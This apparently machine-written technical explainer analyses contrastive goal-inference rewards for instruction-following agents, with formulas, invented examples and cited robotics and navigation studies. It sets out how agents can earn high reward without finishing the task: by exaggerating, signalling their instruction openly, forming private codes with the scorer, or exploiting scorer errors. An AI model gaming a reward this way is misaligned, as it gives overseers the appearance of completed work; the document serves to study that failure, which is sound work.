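# Agents that optimise for distinctiveness instead of task completion under contrastive goal-inference rewards

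## What does it mean to reward an agent for making its instruction recognisable?

A goal-inference reward is a training signal for agents that follow instructions. After the agent acts on an instruction, a second model reads the record of what happened and estimates which instruction the agent was given. The more confidently it picks the right one, the more reward the agent earns. This appeals to researchers because they don't have to write a program that checks whether the task was completed. But an agent can make its instruction easy to identify without completing the task, and the reward depends only on how easy the instruction is to identify. No published study appears to have trained an agent on the purest version of this reward, with a language model as judge, and then measured how often the task went unfinished. The available evidence comes from similar set-ups, some of them close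 to this one.

Reinforcement learning, the underlying method, trains an agent by trial and error. The agent is a program that controls something, such as a robot arm or a simulated walker. It observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and repeats this until the episode ends. Its policy, now almost always a neural network, gives each possible action a probability in each state. The trajectory, written τ, is the record of an episode, which may consist of states and actions, images, or text. A reward function assigns a number to the trajectory or to each step of it, and the learning algorithm makes actions that preceded high totals more probable. The reward is the only information about the designer's wishes that reaches the policy.

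The instruction, written g, is the goal the agent receives in words. The scoring model reads a trajectory and rates how well it fits an instruction. Task completion is whether what the instruction asked for happened. It is meaningful only if someone measures it without the scoring model, for instance by checking the simulator's internal state or by looking at the outcome.

### Why not program the reward?

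People program the reward by hand for a single fixed task, which works well for a board game or a video game, but this is harder for instructions. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can sit anywhere and point any way, and stray blue blocks don't matter, so many arrangements count as success. A hand-written reward has to recognise all the successful arrangements for every instruction the agent might receive. That means writing an interpreter for the whole instruction language. This is tedious for a small artificial language, and for ordinary English in 2018 it amounted to solving language understanding first.

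They solved this by learning the reward. They trained a network on instructions paired with finished states, using states from the agent's own attempts as counter-examples. The agent earned a point whenever the network's estimated probability of a match was above one half. In a grid world with 990 possible instructions about where blocks should stand, the agent reached 99.5% success, compared with 99.9% for the best agent trained on a hand-written reward. The best results required more than 100,000 examples, and with 8,000 the agent reached only 60%.

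Pretrained models have since removed much of that work, because they already relate words to pictures. They also let people ask for things that few could write as a formula, such as safety and comfort, which Rahman and Wachs mention in *Inference-Based Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*. The network of Bahdanau and colleagues classifies whether a state fits a given instruction, whereas goal inference infers the instruction from the agent's behaviour.

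### Three formulas

Three different quantities can serve as the reward. One comes from a language decoder, a network that takes in a trajectory and produces a description word by word. The reward is the probability that it would produce exactly the instruction the agent had. For an instruction made of the words w₁ to wₙ:

R = p(g | τ) = p(w₁ | τ) × p(w₂ | τ, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | τ, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each extra word multiplies the instruction's probability by another number below one, so long instructions score low whatever the agent does, and an implementation has to correct for length. Because the probabilities of all possible sentences sum to one, this reward already compares the instruction with every other string of words in the language, most of which were never tasks the agent might have been given. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, tried this reward with current video-language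 models on robot footage. It did worse than their main method, which asks the model whether the video completes the instruction and uses the log-probability of the answer "True". They suspect that the decoder gives high scores to words for objects that are merely present, so if the instruction is to peel an apple and an apple is in view, the word "apple" scores well even when no peeling is done.

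A similarity score skips the decoding. One network turns the images of the trajectory into a list of numbers, v(τ), another turns the instruction into a list of the same length, t(g), and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them, times a constant α:

R = α · cos( v(τ), t(g) )

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. No other instruction appears in the formula.

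The contrastive reward brings the other instructions in. It starts from any positive raw score s(τ, g), meaning the scoring model's fit between the trajectory and one instruction taken alone. It then divides the true instruction's score by the sum over all K candidates, the true one included:

P(g | τ) = s(τ, g) / [ s(τ, g₁) + s(τ, g₂) + … + s(τ, g_K) ]

If s is the probability that an agent with instruction g would produce this trajectory, and all candidates were equally likely beforehand, then this division is Bayes' rule, and the result is the posterior probability of g given the trajectory. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. Cosines can be negative, so they need exponentiating first, with a temperature T: s = exp(cos / T). The choice of T can change the posterior substantially. Suppose two instructions have cosines of 0.25 and 0.23. The posterior of the better one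 is 0.505 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 0.01.

The raw scores of different instructions also have to be comparable with one another. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, work this out for a demonstrator who favours high-reward trajectories but acts somewhat randomly:

P(g | τ) ∝ P(g) · exp( total reward of τ under g − log Z_g )

Here Z_g is the sum of the exponentiated reward over all the trajectories the environment allows, and a larger Z_g lowers a goal's posterior. Nearly any behaviour satisfies the goal "Stay inside the building", so its Z_g is large, and satisfying it is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing it. Wantlin and colleagues prove that one earlier imitation method, which leaves out this term, systematically misidentifies the demonstrator's goal. They infer goals in order to imitate, and they don't reward the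 agent for being recognisable. But the same error could arise when a language model rates goals, because its ratings need not account for Z_g.

### The matching critic

Indoor navigation was an early, direct application of the decoding reward. In the Room-to-Room benchmark, an agent is placed in a 3D scan of a real building and given written directions, which average 29 words. It succeeds if it stops within three metres of the target. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, built a "matching critic" for this task. The critic is a small recurrent network of a kind that has since been superseded, but its mechanism is easy to see.

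The critic is a decoder that learns from human routes paired with the directions people wrote for them, and after that it stays fixed. The navigator starts by copying the human routes, which gives it a reasonable policy. Then reinforcement learning begins. The navigator receives directions and walks a path. The critic encodes the path and computes the probability of each word of the original directions, and the result, corrected for length, is the reward. It does not stand alone, though. With a weight δ it joins a reward from the simulator, which has the target's coordinates and pays for progress and arrival:

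total reward = environment reward + δ · p(g | τ)

The critic contributed modestly to the result. In buildings absent from training, the full system succeeded on 42.5% of instructions, compared with 40.6% without the critic. In familiar buildings, removing the critic made no real difference (67.4% with it, 67.6% without).

A second experiment comes much closer to a pure goal-inference reward. Wang and colleagues put the trained navigator into the unfamiliar buildings with directions but no target locations. It tried several paths for each instruction and learned to imitate the one the critic scored highest. Its success rate rose from 42.5% to 61.3%, and its average path shrank from 14.8 to 9.1 metres. This large gain, with the critic as the only guide, is real evidence in favour of the reward. But it was an easy test, because the critic only chose among paths from a policy that had already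 trained on the distance to the target, which left little room for strange behaviour.

Wang and colleagues also report critic scores for two individual runs. In one, the agent climbed the stairs and stopped exactly where it should, scoring 0.53. In the other, it was supposed to wait in the laundry room but stopped 5.5 metres away, scoring 0.54. The instructions differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, most of the words in the second instruction describe the walk, which the agent completed, and missing the ending lowered its score very little.

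### InfeRL

A more recent system, InfeRL, uses the similarity score. It appeared in a 2025 conference abstract, *Intent-Based Reward Inference for Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, and Rahman and Wachs followed with a full paper in 2026. At every step, CLIP, a pretrained model that maps images and text into the same space, compares the latest frames with the written goal. The agent trains only on the scaled cosine similarity between the two, without the environment's own reward.

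On CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole balanced, the agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to spin in place when given a text instruction to do so, which is quite unlike its usual walk. A two-legged walker with the goal "a robot walking upright steadily" learned a stable upright gait but walked backwards, which the goal's wording allows.

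In a side test, Rahman and Wachs measured how closely the inferred reward's ranking of a set of trajectories matched the true reward's ranking, on a scale from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For CartPole, the score was 0.981 when the goal was to keep the pole upright and 0.979 when the goal was for the pole to have fallen over and lie flat. For the walker, with trajectories from a half-trained policy, the score was 0.859 for walking upright and 0.876 for lying collapsed on the ground. If the reward depended on the instruction, opposite instructions should produce roughly opposite rankings.

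The CartPole figures seem more likely to reflect episode length than the robust ranking that Rahman and Wachs infer from them. Each step may add a small positive similarity whatever the instruction, so longer episodes would collect more reward under any goal, and CartPole's true reward also increases with episode length. An agent could then learn to balance the pole from a reward that carried almost no information about the instruction. The spinning ant is better evidence that the wording of the instruction affected what the agent learned.

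An inferred reward that ranks trajectories correctly isn't quite enough to make training safe, although they also argue that it is. For example, three trajectories might have true returns of 0, 1 and 1.1 and inferred returns of 0, 1 and 10. If a policy switches from always producing the middle trajectory to producing the best or the worst with equal probability, its average inferred return rises from 1 to 5 while its average true return falls from 1 to 0.55.

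### Why this and not something else?

Comparing an agent's scores across instructions cancels anything the score gives to every instruction equally. This kind of comparison comes from the study of conversation, where listeners draw conclusions from why a speaker said one thing and not another. The rational speech acts model expresses this reasoning mathematically. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the model with a small game. There is a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and may say one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

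literal listener: L₀(object | word) ∝ prior(object) × truth(word, object)

speaker: S₁(word | object) ∝ exp( α [ log L₀(object | word) − cost(word) ] )

pragmatic listener: L₁(object | word) ∝ prior(object) × S₁(word | object)

When the literal listener hears "blue", it gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 0.5 each. The word "circle" identifies the blue circle uniquely, so at α = 1 a speaker who means that object says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. No single word identifies the blue square, and a speaker who means it says "blue" half the time. A listener who reasons about the speaker gives the square a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33) = 0.6 and the circle 0.4, because a speaker who meant the circle would more likely have said "circle".

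The same reasoning helps agents follow directions. *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (Fried, Andreas and Klein, 2017) describes an agent told to walk along the blue carpet past two objects. An ordinary model walks too far, since the longer path also passes two objects. The pragmatic model stops earlier, because "go to the sofa" would have been an easier way to describe the longer path. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to preferences. A customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight" instead of "the expensive flight", when both phrases describe the same flight, reveals that the airline matters.

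In *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018) generated up to 40 candidate routes for each instruction and chose among them mostly by the probability a decoder assigned to the instruction given each route. The matching critic of Wang and colleagues uses a decoder of much the same design to provide a training reward.

If an instruction replaces the object and a trajectory replaces the word, L₀ becomes the contrastive posterior, which is a raw score divided by its sum over the alternative instructions. An agent trained on the logarithm of that posterior acts as the speaker. The original model penalises the speaker for words that take more effort to produce, and the speaker gains nothing from a false word because its truth value is zero. A neural scoring model provides neither check by itself. *Reasoning About Pragmatics with Neural Listeners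 and Speakers* (2016) had already raised the concern that a speaker might exploit the strange behaviour of an imperfect learned listener.

### Dithering near a table

An example with invented numbers shows why the comparison is still attractive. A robot arm is instructed to move a cup from a table to a shelf. The alternative instructions are to put the cup in the sink or in the box. The arm can either hover near the cup, with everything in view, or put the cup on the shelf. The scoring model rates both trajectories under all three instructions.

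| Behaviour | Shelf (true) | Sink | Box | Posterior of "shelf" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dithers near the table | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33 |
| Puts the cup on the shelf | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.18 / 0.22 = 0.82 |

An agent that trains on the raw score learns to dither, because dithering scores 0.20 and completing the task scores 0.18. That small difference could come from something as minor as the gripper hiding the cup at the end. Under the posterior, completing the task scores much higher than dithering. Dithering fits the shelf no better than it fits the sink, so it gets the same reward as a blind guess among the three instructions.

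The mutual information between instruction and trajectory is how much, on average, knowing the trajectory reduces uncertainty about the instruction. With K equally likely instructions, it is at least log K plus the average log posterior of the true instruction. If the agent dithers under all three instructions, this lower bound is log 3 + log ⅓ = 0. If the agent completes all three as recognisably as in the table, the bound is about 1.3 bits out of a possible 1.58.

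Both rows have real counterparts. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model is shown a single move in a block-stacking puzzle that could be a step towards many of the candidate goals, and it gives every one of them the same likelihood. For the completed task, Chen and colleagues scored 150 videos of successful robot episodes under the right instruction and under wrong ones. The average log-probability of "True" was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with a wrong one, or roughly 0.19 and 0.006 as probabilities. But those videos all show finished tasks, and the reward is calculated without checking where the cup ended up. Any other behaviour that scored 0.18, 0.02 and 0.02 would earn the same 0.82, even if the cup were still on the table.

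## Why can this reward be high when the task is not done?

The arm that hovered near the table earned a low posterior because its trajectory fitted all three instructions equally well. A trajectory can also fit all three badly. Suppose the arm leaves the cup in place and sweeps its empty gripper up towards the shelf and back. The scoring model gives this trajectory a low score under every instruction, but the score is highest for the shelf. The numbers are again invented.

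| Behaviour | Shelf (true) | Sink | Box | Posterior of "shelf" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dithers near the table | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Puts the cup on the shelf | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Makes an odd gesture | 0.009 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.009 / 0.0092 = 0.98 |

The gesture gets a higher reward than the completed task, even though its raw score for the true instruction is only a twentieth as large. Any factor common to all of a trajectory's raw scores cancels, so the reward depends only on the ratios between them. The gesture fits the shelf 90 times better than the sink, compared with 9 times better for the completed task.

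This is correct for inference, because an observer who has already seen the gesture only needs to ask which instruction makes it most likely, however unlikely it was overall. But an agent in training chooses what to do, so it can drift towards trajectories that are very improbable under every instruction and slightly less improbable under its own. The correction term Z_g of Wantlin and colleagues doesn't prevent this. It shifts the balance between two instructions by the same amount for every trajectory, so it can't penalise a particular trajectory for being improbable.

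Some planners use this ratio as the agent's whole reward. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I’m doing*, wanted agents whose goals people could read from their actions. For an agent with goal n, their reward for taking action a in state x is

r(x, a) = exp( β Qₙ(x, a) ) / Σₘ exp( β Qₘ(x, a) )

Here Qₘ(x, a) is the total reward the agent could still collect under goal m if it took action a now and acted perfectly afterwards, and β is a constant. Adding the same number to the Q-value of every goal doesn't change the goal-inference reward, so a step that sets the agent back under every goal can earn as much as a step forward if the differences between the Q-values stay the same. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) still builds on the goal-inference reward.

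### Odd behaviour with excellent ratios

The way many scoring models learn makes their raw scores less useful as a safeguard. A common training loss, InfoNCE, presents one image with several captions and trains the network to pick the caption that belongs to it. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, derive what a perfectly trained network would output. With an image or trajectory τ, an instruction g and a temperature T, it is

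f(τ, g) = T · log[ p(g | τ) / p(g) ] + b(τ)

The offset b(τ) can be any number that depends only on the image. It cancels whenever the network compares captions for one image, so the loss never corrects it. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) prove the equivalent result in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, that InfoNCE fixes the score only up to a multiplicative factor. A designer who wanted to reject the gesture for its low raw score would therefore have no reliable threshold. Models like CLIP also learn to pick the right image for a caption, which in the ideal case reduces the offset to a single unknown constant for all images.

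The same arithmetic has been measured in text generation. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) scores each possible next word fragment by its log-probability under a large language model minus its log-probability under a small one, to favour what only the large model has learned. In a passage where "1961" was a correct continuation, the fragment "NetMessage" got the top score, 10.6, because the large model gave it a probability of 3 in a billion and the small one 8 in 100 trillion. Correct fragments can also score low. After "unic", both models gave the fragment that completes "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so it scored 0.0006.

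Li and colleagues address both errors by considering only tokens to which the large model gives at least a tenth of the probability it gives its top token. *LoopCD* (2026) adopts the same rule for the same reason. Neither method trains an agent, and both compare two models rather than two instructions. Still, the top-scoring token was nonsense, and it ranked first because of the ratio between the two models' probabilities.

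In a planning paper, *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) describe an office robot that is delivering coffee while its supervisor considers only two possible goals, coffee and mail. The robot can take an extremely roundabout route and still get the highest posterior for coffee, as long as the route would be even worse for delivering mail. They trace this to an assumption in earlier work that the observer never doubts the list of goals. So they add a catch-all hypothesis, "something I haven't thought of", which gives every behaviour the same small probability. A bizarre route then mostly raises the probability of the catch-all.

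In the cup example, the size of that small probability determines whether the gesture or the completed task scores higher. If the catch-all adds 0.01 to every denominator, the gesture's score falls to 0.009 / 0.0192 = 0.47 and the completed task's only to 0.78. If it adds 0.001, the gesture still scores higher, at 0.88 to 0.81. The order changes at about 0.002, but the theory doesn't specify where that point lies for a real scoring model.

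### Two goals on a line

A smaller example can be solved completely. An agent chooses a position x on a line. The two possible instructions are "go to 0" and "go to 1", equally likely beforehand, and the agent's is "go to 1". The observer, which plays the part of the scoring model, expects agents to stop near their goal with a Gaussian (bell-curve) error of standard deviation 0.5. Leaving out a constant that cancels, the raw score is

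s(x, g) = exp( −(x − g)² / (2 · 0.5²) ) = exp( −2(x − g)² )

The logarithm of the odds in favour of goal 1 is the difference between the two exponents:

log-odds = −2(x − 1)² + 2x² = 4x − 2

The squared terms cancel and leave a straight line that rises without end. The posterior is 1 / (1 + exp(−(4x − 2))).

| Position x | Raw score, goal 1 | Raw score, goal 0 | Posterior of goal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
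| 1 (the target) | 1 | 0.135 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.0003 | 0.9975 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.000000015 | 0.99995 |

Standing exactly on the target earns 0.881, and every step beyond it earns more, so no finite position is best. An agent at 3 is twice as far from the target as an agent at the wrong goal, yet it earns a nearly perfect score. The incentive to overshoot is strongest when the observer expects agents to be imprecise. With a standard deviation of 1, the target itself earns only 0.62. With 0.25, it earns 0.9997, so there is almost nothing to gain by overshooting.

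A third possible goal at position 2 changes the answer. The posterior becomes

P(goal 1 | x) = 1 / ( 1 + e⁻² · [ e^(−4(x−1)) + e^(4(x−1)) ] )

The bracket is now symmetric around its minimum at x = 1, so the best position is exactly the target, with a posterior of 0.787. Going on to 2 would cut the reward to 0.12. Only the alternative goals have changed, while the target and the error the observer expects are the same as before. If the third goal is at 3 instead, the best position is about 1.44, a moderate overshoot, with a posterior of 0.97. The alternatives therefore determine whether the agent overshoots, in which direction, and how far.

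In more dimensions, the same Gaussian observer stops the agent from moving away indefinitely only if the alternatives surround the target. Otherwise the agent can move away from all of them at once in some direction, and its reward keeps rising the further it goes. Surrounding a point takes at least one more alternative than there are dimensions, so two are needed on a line, three on a plane, and hundreds in the space where CLIP places images and text. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) gives an example in motion planning, where the path that makes a goal most recognisable curves away from the other goals.

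Cosine similarity treats all CLIP vectors as having length 1, so a trajectory can't go infinitely far, but it can still go too far. Suppose the text vectors of two instructions have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, and the temperature is 0.1. A trajectory whose vector matches the true instruction perfectly has cosines of 1 and 0.8, which gives a posterior of 0.88. The highest possible posterior, 0.998, comes from a vector with a cosine of 0.32 with the true instruction and −0.32 with the other. That trajectory fits its instruction much worse by the scoring model's own measure. Perhaps no real video produces such a vector, but videos whose vectors are closer to it get higher rewards.

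Many neural classifiers share the linear behaviour of the Gaussian example. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and far enough from the origin in a given direction it becomes a single linear function. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that, under a mild condition, moving an input far enough in almost any direction brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 1. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class, which works much like the catch-all, removes the effect. The 2018 theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values are bounded.

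There is also evidence in the other direction. *Learning More Skills Through Optimistic Exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) describes scoring models whose predictions become less confident in unfamiliar states, which lowers the reward and discourages the agent from going there. But those models were still learning from the agent's own behaviour, and neither result establishes how a large pretrained model scores trajectories unlike its training data.

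### Almost nothing left to earn

An agent may also start on the task in a perfectly ordinary way and then have no reason to finish. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the posterior, with N equally likely instructions. A blind guess has probability 1/N, so the gain over guessing is

log P(g | τ) − log(1/N) = log N + log P(g | τ) ≤ log N

Strouse and colleagues use this reward with arbitrary codes in place of instructions. With N codes, the reward is zero when the scoring model does no better than chance and log N when it identifies the code with certainty. With three instructions, the maximum is 1.58 bits. The odd gesture earns 1.55 bits, while putting the cup on the shelf earns only 1.3.

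Suppose the arm picks up the cup and starts towards the shelf, and the posterior reaches 0.99 while the cup is still in the air. Everything the arm does after that, including putting the cup down, can add at most 0.015 bits. A longer list of instructions doesn't by itself fix this. With 3,000 instructions, the maximum reward rises to 11.6 bits, but the increase comes from telling more instructions apart, and going from 0.99 to certainty still adds only 0.015 bits. The log reward has no lower limit, so training can heavily penalise a trajectory that looks like the wrong instruction, but it barely rewards finishing the task. A small penalty for effort, or ordinary noise in the training signal, can outweigh that remaining reward.

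Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) encountered this problem with a planner in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*. Their agent moves through a grid with three possible goals, and the observer can see it only in one row and at the goal. At each step, the agent receives a penalty that grows with the distance between the observer's belief and the truth. Once the agent has crossed the visible row on the left, the observer is nearly certain of the left goal, so the penalties become tiny and the algorithm has trouble finding a policy that reliably reaches the goal. Lepers and colleagues therefore added penalties of 0.01 per move and 1 for hitting a wall.

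With that cost, the agent does reach the goal, but first it heads for the leftmost visible cell and returns to it several times, strengthening the observer's belief each time. When the middle goal was the true one, the discounted movement cost was 0.18, compared with 0.11 for an agent that ignored the observer. The back-and-forth disappeared when little of the path remained. This observer is an exact Bayesian calculation that involves no language, so a badly trained scoring model can't explain the behaviour.

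In tests of a related reward, for making the next action easy to predict, the agent could fail completely. Without the movement penalty, it settled in a hidden part of the maze and chose "down" forever. The observer was wrong about where the agent was, but kept predicting "down" correctly.

When an agent receives the reward at every step, finishing the task can reduce its total reward. Faria and colleagues' formula gives a positive reward for each action. Suppose an episode ends on arrival, the agent earns 0.98 per step, and each later step counts 1% less than the one before. Arriving after ten steps then earns about 9.4 in total, while staying recognisable for ever without arriving earns 98. The penalty in Lepers and colleagues' planner avoids this problem because delay never earns anything there.

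The reward in skill discovery, which trains agents to produce distinguishable behaviours without giving them a task, has the same ceiling. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) notes that mutual information reaches its maximum once two behaviours no longer overlap, so the agent gains nothing by making them more different. According to *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025), minimal differences are enough if the scoring model can detect them. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) notes that agents trained this way often learn "static" skills that cover few states. The agent in the line example goes too far, while here it can stop almost immediately, but both problems arise because the reward is based on the difference between instructions.

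### When recognition does mean completion

The reward is safe to maximise when the most recognisable trajectory the agent can produce completes the task. An ideal checker, which gives a raw score of 1 if the outcome happened and a tiny positive number otherwise, comes close to guaranteeing this. With this checker, leaving the cup on the table gives a posterior of one third, and putting it on the shelf gives nearly 1.

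This works because the cup can't be both on the shelf and in the sink. Suppose "clear the table" replaces "put it in the box", and the cup is the only thing on the table. Shelving the cup now satisfies two instructions, so the posterior for the shelf instruction drops to one half. The agent can raise it again by shelving the cup and then dropping something else on the table, so it completes the task but is also rewarded for making a mess.

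The choice of alternatives can also give the agent a reason to finish. If the instruction "hold the cup above the shelf" is added, the half-finished trajectory that had a posterior of 0.99 fits it at least as well as the true instruction. The posterior then falls to one half or lower, and the agent has to put the cup down to get a higher reward. This only works if someone thinks of such almost-finished outcomes in advance and the scoring model can distinguish them from the finished task.

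Restricting the agent's choices also helps. In one of Faria and colleagues' mazes, a shortest path to goal B runs straight through goal A, and another path of the same length avoids A. An agent that must take a shortest path can choose the one that avoids A, which makes its goal clearer, without travelling farther. Wang and colleagues' navigator was in a similar position when the critic chose among its paths.

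### Four ways to score without finishing

The agent on the line gets its score by going in the right direction but further than the task requires, to where the alternative goals fit its behaviour worst. The arm could do the same by carrying the cup past the shelf, as far from the sink and the box as it can reach.

The agent and the scoring model can develop an arbitrary code if they learn together. The arm might tilt its gripper by one degree for the shelf, two for the sink and three for the box. A scoring model that trains on these tilts will soon identify every instruction, and the reward reaches its ceiling of log 3 without the cup moving. Strouse and colleagues describe such a pair as playing a "cooperative communication game" in which the trajectory is the message. They also concede that the value of more distinguishable behaviours isn't obvious, and they measure usefulness separately.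 If the scoring model stays fixed, the agent has to find signals that the model already responds to.

Open signalling relies on meanings already encoded in the scoring model. An agent that can write might print "I was told to put the cup on the shelf". An agent with the sink instruction would rarely write that, so a posterior close to 1 for the shelf instruction is correct. A catch-all hypothesis offers little protection, because announcing one's instructions isn't bizarre. Sreedharan and colleagues note that people who know an agent is trying to be understood may more readily accept inefficient behaviour as an attempt to communicate.

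Exaggeration, codes and open signalling all work even when the observer applies Bayes' rule correctly to its model of the agent. The observer correctly infers that the agent had the shelf instruction. The designer's mistake is to treat that inference as evidence that the cup is on the shelf. A scoring model that is better at identifying instructions would not correct this mistake, and might detect the signals more easily.

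Exploiting scorer errors differs from the other three causes because the raw scores are wrong. Glare on the camera or an unusual gripper angle might make the network return 0.9 for the shelf, even though agents with that instruction are no more likely than others to produce such an image. A better network would remove this error. A designer can't tell from the reward curve alone which of the four causes is present, since all of them appear as a rising posterior. Showing the trajectories to people who don't know the instruction would narrow down the cause. If they can name the instruction and the task is still undone, the agent is probably exaggerating or signalling. If they can't, a private code or an error in the scoring model is more likely.

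## Does optimising for recognition make behaviour exaggerated?

The best evidence on exaggeration comes from robotics, where researchers have produced it deliberately since 2013. When a robot and a person are clearing the last two objects from a table, the person can take one if they can tell early that the robot is reaching for the other. The robot therefore plans a movement that reveals its goal as early as possible. The planner works much like a contrastive goal-inference reward: a model of the observer computes a posterior over the possible goals, and the robot moves to raise the posterior of its own goal. Unlike those rewards, the observer model is a formula about distances and involves no language, and the robot plans its path instead of learning by trial and error. But researchers have tested these movements on people, which is rare for goal-inference rewards.

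### Predictable and legible motion

In 2013, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion from legible motion, a distinction the field still uses. A motion is predictable if someone who already knows the goal would have expected it. It is legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the motion. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) compare the difference to handwriting, because people write a diary in their usual hand but write more carefully when someone else has to read it.

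Both definitions need an assumption about what the observer expects. The model assumes that the observer expects efficient movement. It gives each trajectory τ a cost C(τ) and makes costlier trajectories exponentially less probable:

predictability(τ) = exp( −C(τ) )

The cost is usually the squared speed added up over the movement, which makes a straight line at constant speed the most predictable path. For legibility, the observer has watched the hand go from its start S to its present position Q. If V_G(Q) is the lowest cost at which the hand could still get from Q to goal G, then

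P(G | movement so far) ∝ P(G) · exp( −C(so far) − V_G(Q) ) / exp( −V_G(S) )

The formula compares the lowest cost of reaching G through the observed movement with the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. A goal is therefore probable if the hand has made an efficient start towards it. The cost of the movement so far, C(so far), is the same for every goal, so it cancels, as the common factor did for the robot arm's odd gesture. This means that the probabilities depend on the hand's present position but not on how wasteful its route there was.

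The legibility score is the average posterior of the true goal G* over the whole movement, weighted towards the beginning:

legibility(τ) = ∫ P(G* | movement up to t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A typical weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration. It is largest at the start and falls to zero at the end.

### Why the path bends

Dragan and Srinivasa had turned this score into a planner a year earlier in *Generating Legible Motion*. The planner starts from the straight path and calculates how a small shift of each point would change the score. It then moves the whole path slightly in the direction that improves the score, keeping it smooth, and repeats.

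With two objects, a target on the right and an alternative on the left, the posterior changes with the hand's position at a rate of

P(right) · P(left) · ( slope of V_left − slope of V_right )

Under the squared-speed cost, V grows with the square of the distance to the object. The difference between the two slopes is then the same wherever the hand is, and it points from the left object towards the right one. As in the Gaussian example, the planner can always gain by going further out. Dragan and Srinivasa use this to prove that optimising legibility can make a path arbitrarily unpredictable.

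In an invented example, the hand starts at (0, 0), the target is at (1, 4) and the other object is at (−1, 4). If V is half the squared distance, the log-odds in favour of the target at position (x, y) are 2x.

| Position of the hand | Posterior of the target |
|---|---|
| (0.5, 2), halfway along the straight path | 0.73 |
| (1.5, 2), one unit further right | 0.95 |
| (2.5, 2), two units further right | 0.993 |
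| (2.5, 0), no closer to the row of objects than at the start | 0.993 |

The y-coordinate no longer appears. In the last row, the observer model assigns the goal a probability close to 1, even though the hand is slightly further from the target than when it started.

Nobody programmed exaggeration, one of the twelve principles of Disney animation, into the planner. The path bends more when the objects are closer together, because the straight path is then more ambiguous. As on the line, alternatives on both sides of the target remove the incentive to exaggerate, and the most legible path is straight. Exaggeration can also reduce the safety margin. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's scenes, the cost function penalised approaching an obstacle, but the legible path still went much closer to the obstacle than the predictable one, because that side was further from the other object.

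### The trust region

Their remedy is to optimise legibility only within a trust region, the set of paths whose cost doesn't exceed a limit, C(τ) ≤ β. Once the path reaches the limit, each update removes the part of the change that would raise the cost further, so the planner can still change where the path bends but can't make it bend more overall.

The reason for the limit is that a real person who sees a very strange movement may stop comparing the two objects and decide that the robot is broken or is after something else. Dragan, in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, describes the limit as a stand-in for this "something else" hypothesis, which the observer model lacks. The limit keeps the path where that hypothesis would stay improbable. Sreedharan and colleagues later added a similar catch-all hypothesis to their observer. Dragan concedes that the limit only approximates a proper inference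 and that someone has to tune β or learn it from users.

### What observers made of it

An experiment with 432 people tested the distinction between legible and predictable motion before the planner existed. Participants watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm reaching for one of two objects. Some were told to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. They scored higher for answering correctly sooner, and zero for a wrong answer. The average score was 6.75 for legible movements and 5.73 for predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The difference was statistically significant but accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores.

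Others rated how well the movement matched their expectations. The direct path was rated highest for the dot and the human arm, but not for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so large that it would have to come round from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. The cost function was wrong for these observers, and the rest of the method depends on it. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) still call the assumption of a cost shared by robot and observer "convenient but restrictive". They propose estimating what people expect from the movements people demonstrate and from when they step in to correct the robot.

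Dragan and Srinivasa tested the trust region in a separate online experiment, recruiting 320 people and keeping 297 responses. Each person watched one slow, 28-second video of a dot heading for one of two goals, and stopped it when confident of the goal. Of the seven versions, one showed the direct path, labelled β = 0, and the other six showed the most legible paths under limits that doubled from 10 to 320. Every path with β of 20 or more did significantly better than the direct one, and the average peaked at β = 40. Dragan and Srinivasa had predicted a decline with further exaggeration, but the average didn't fall significantly even at 320.

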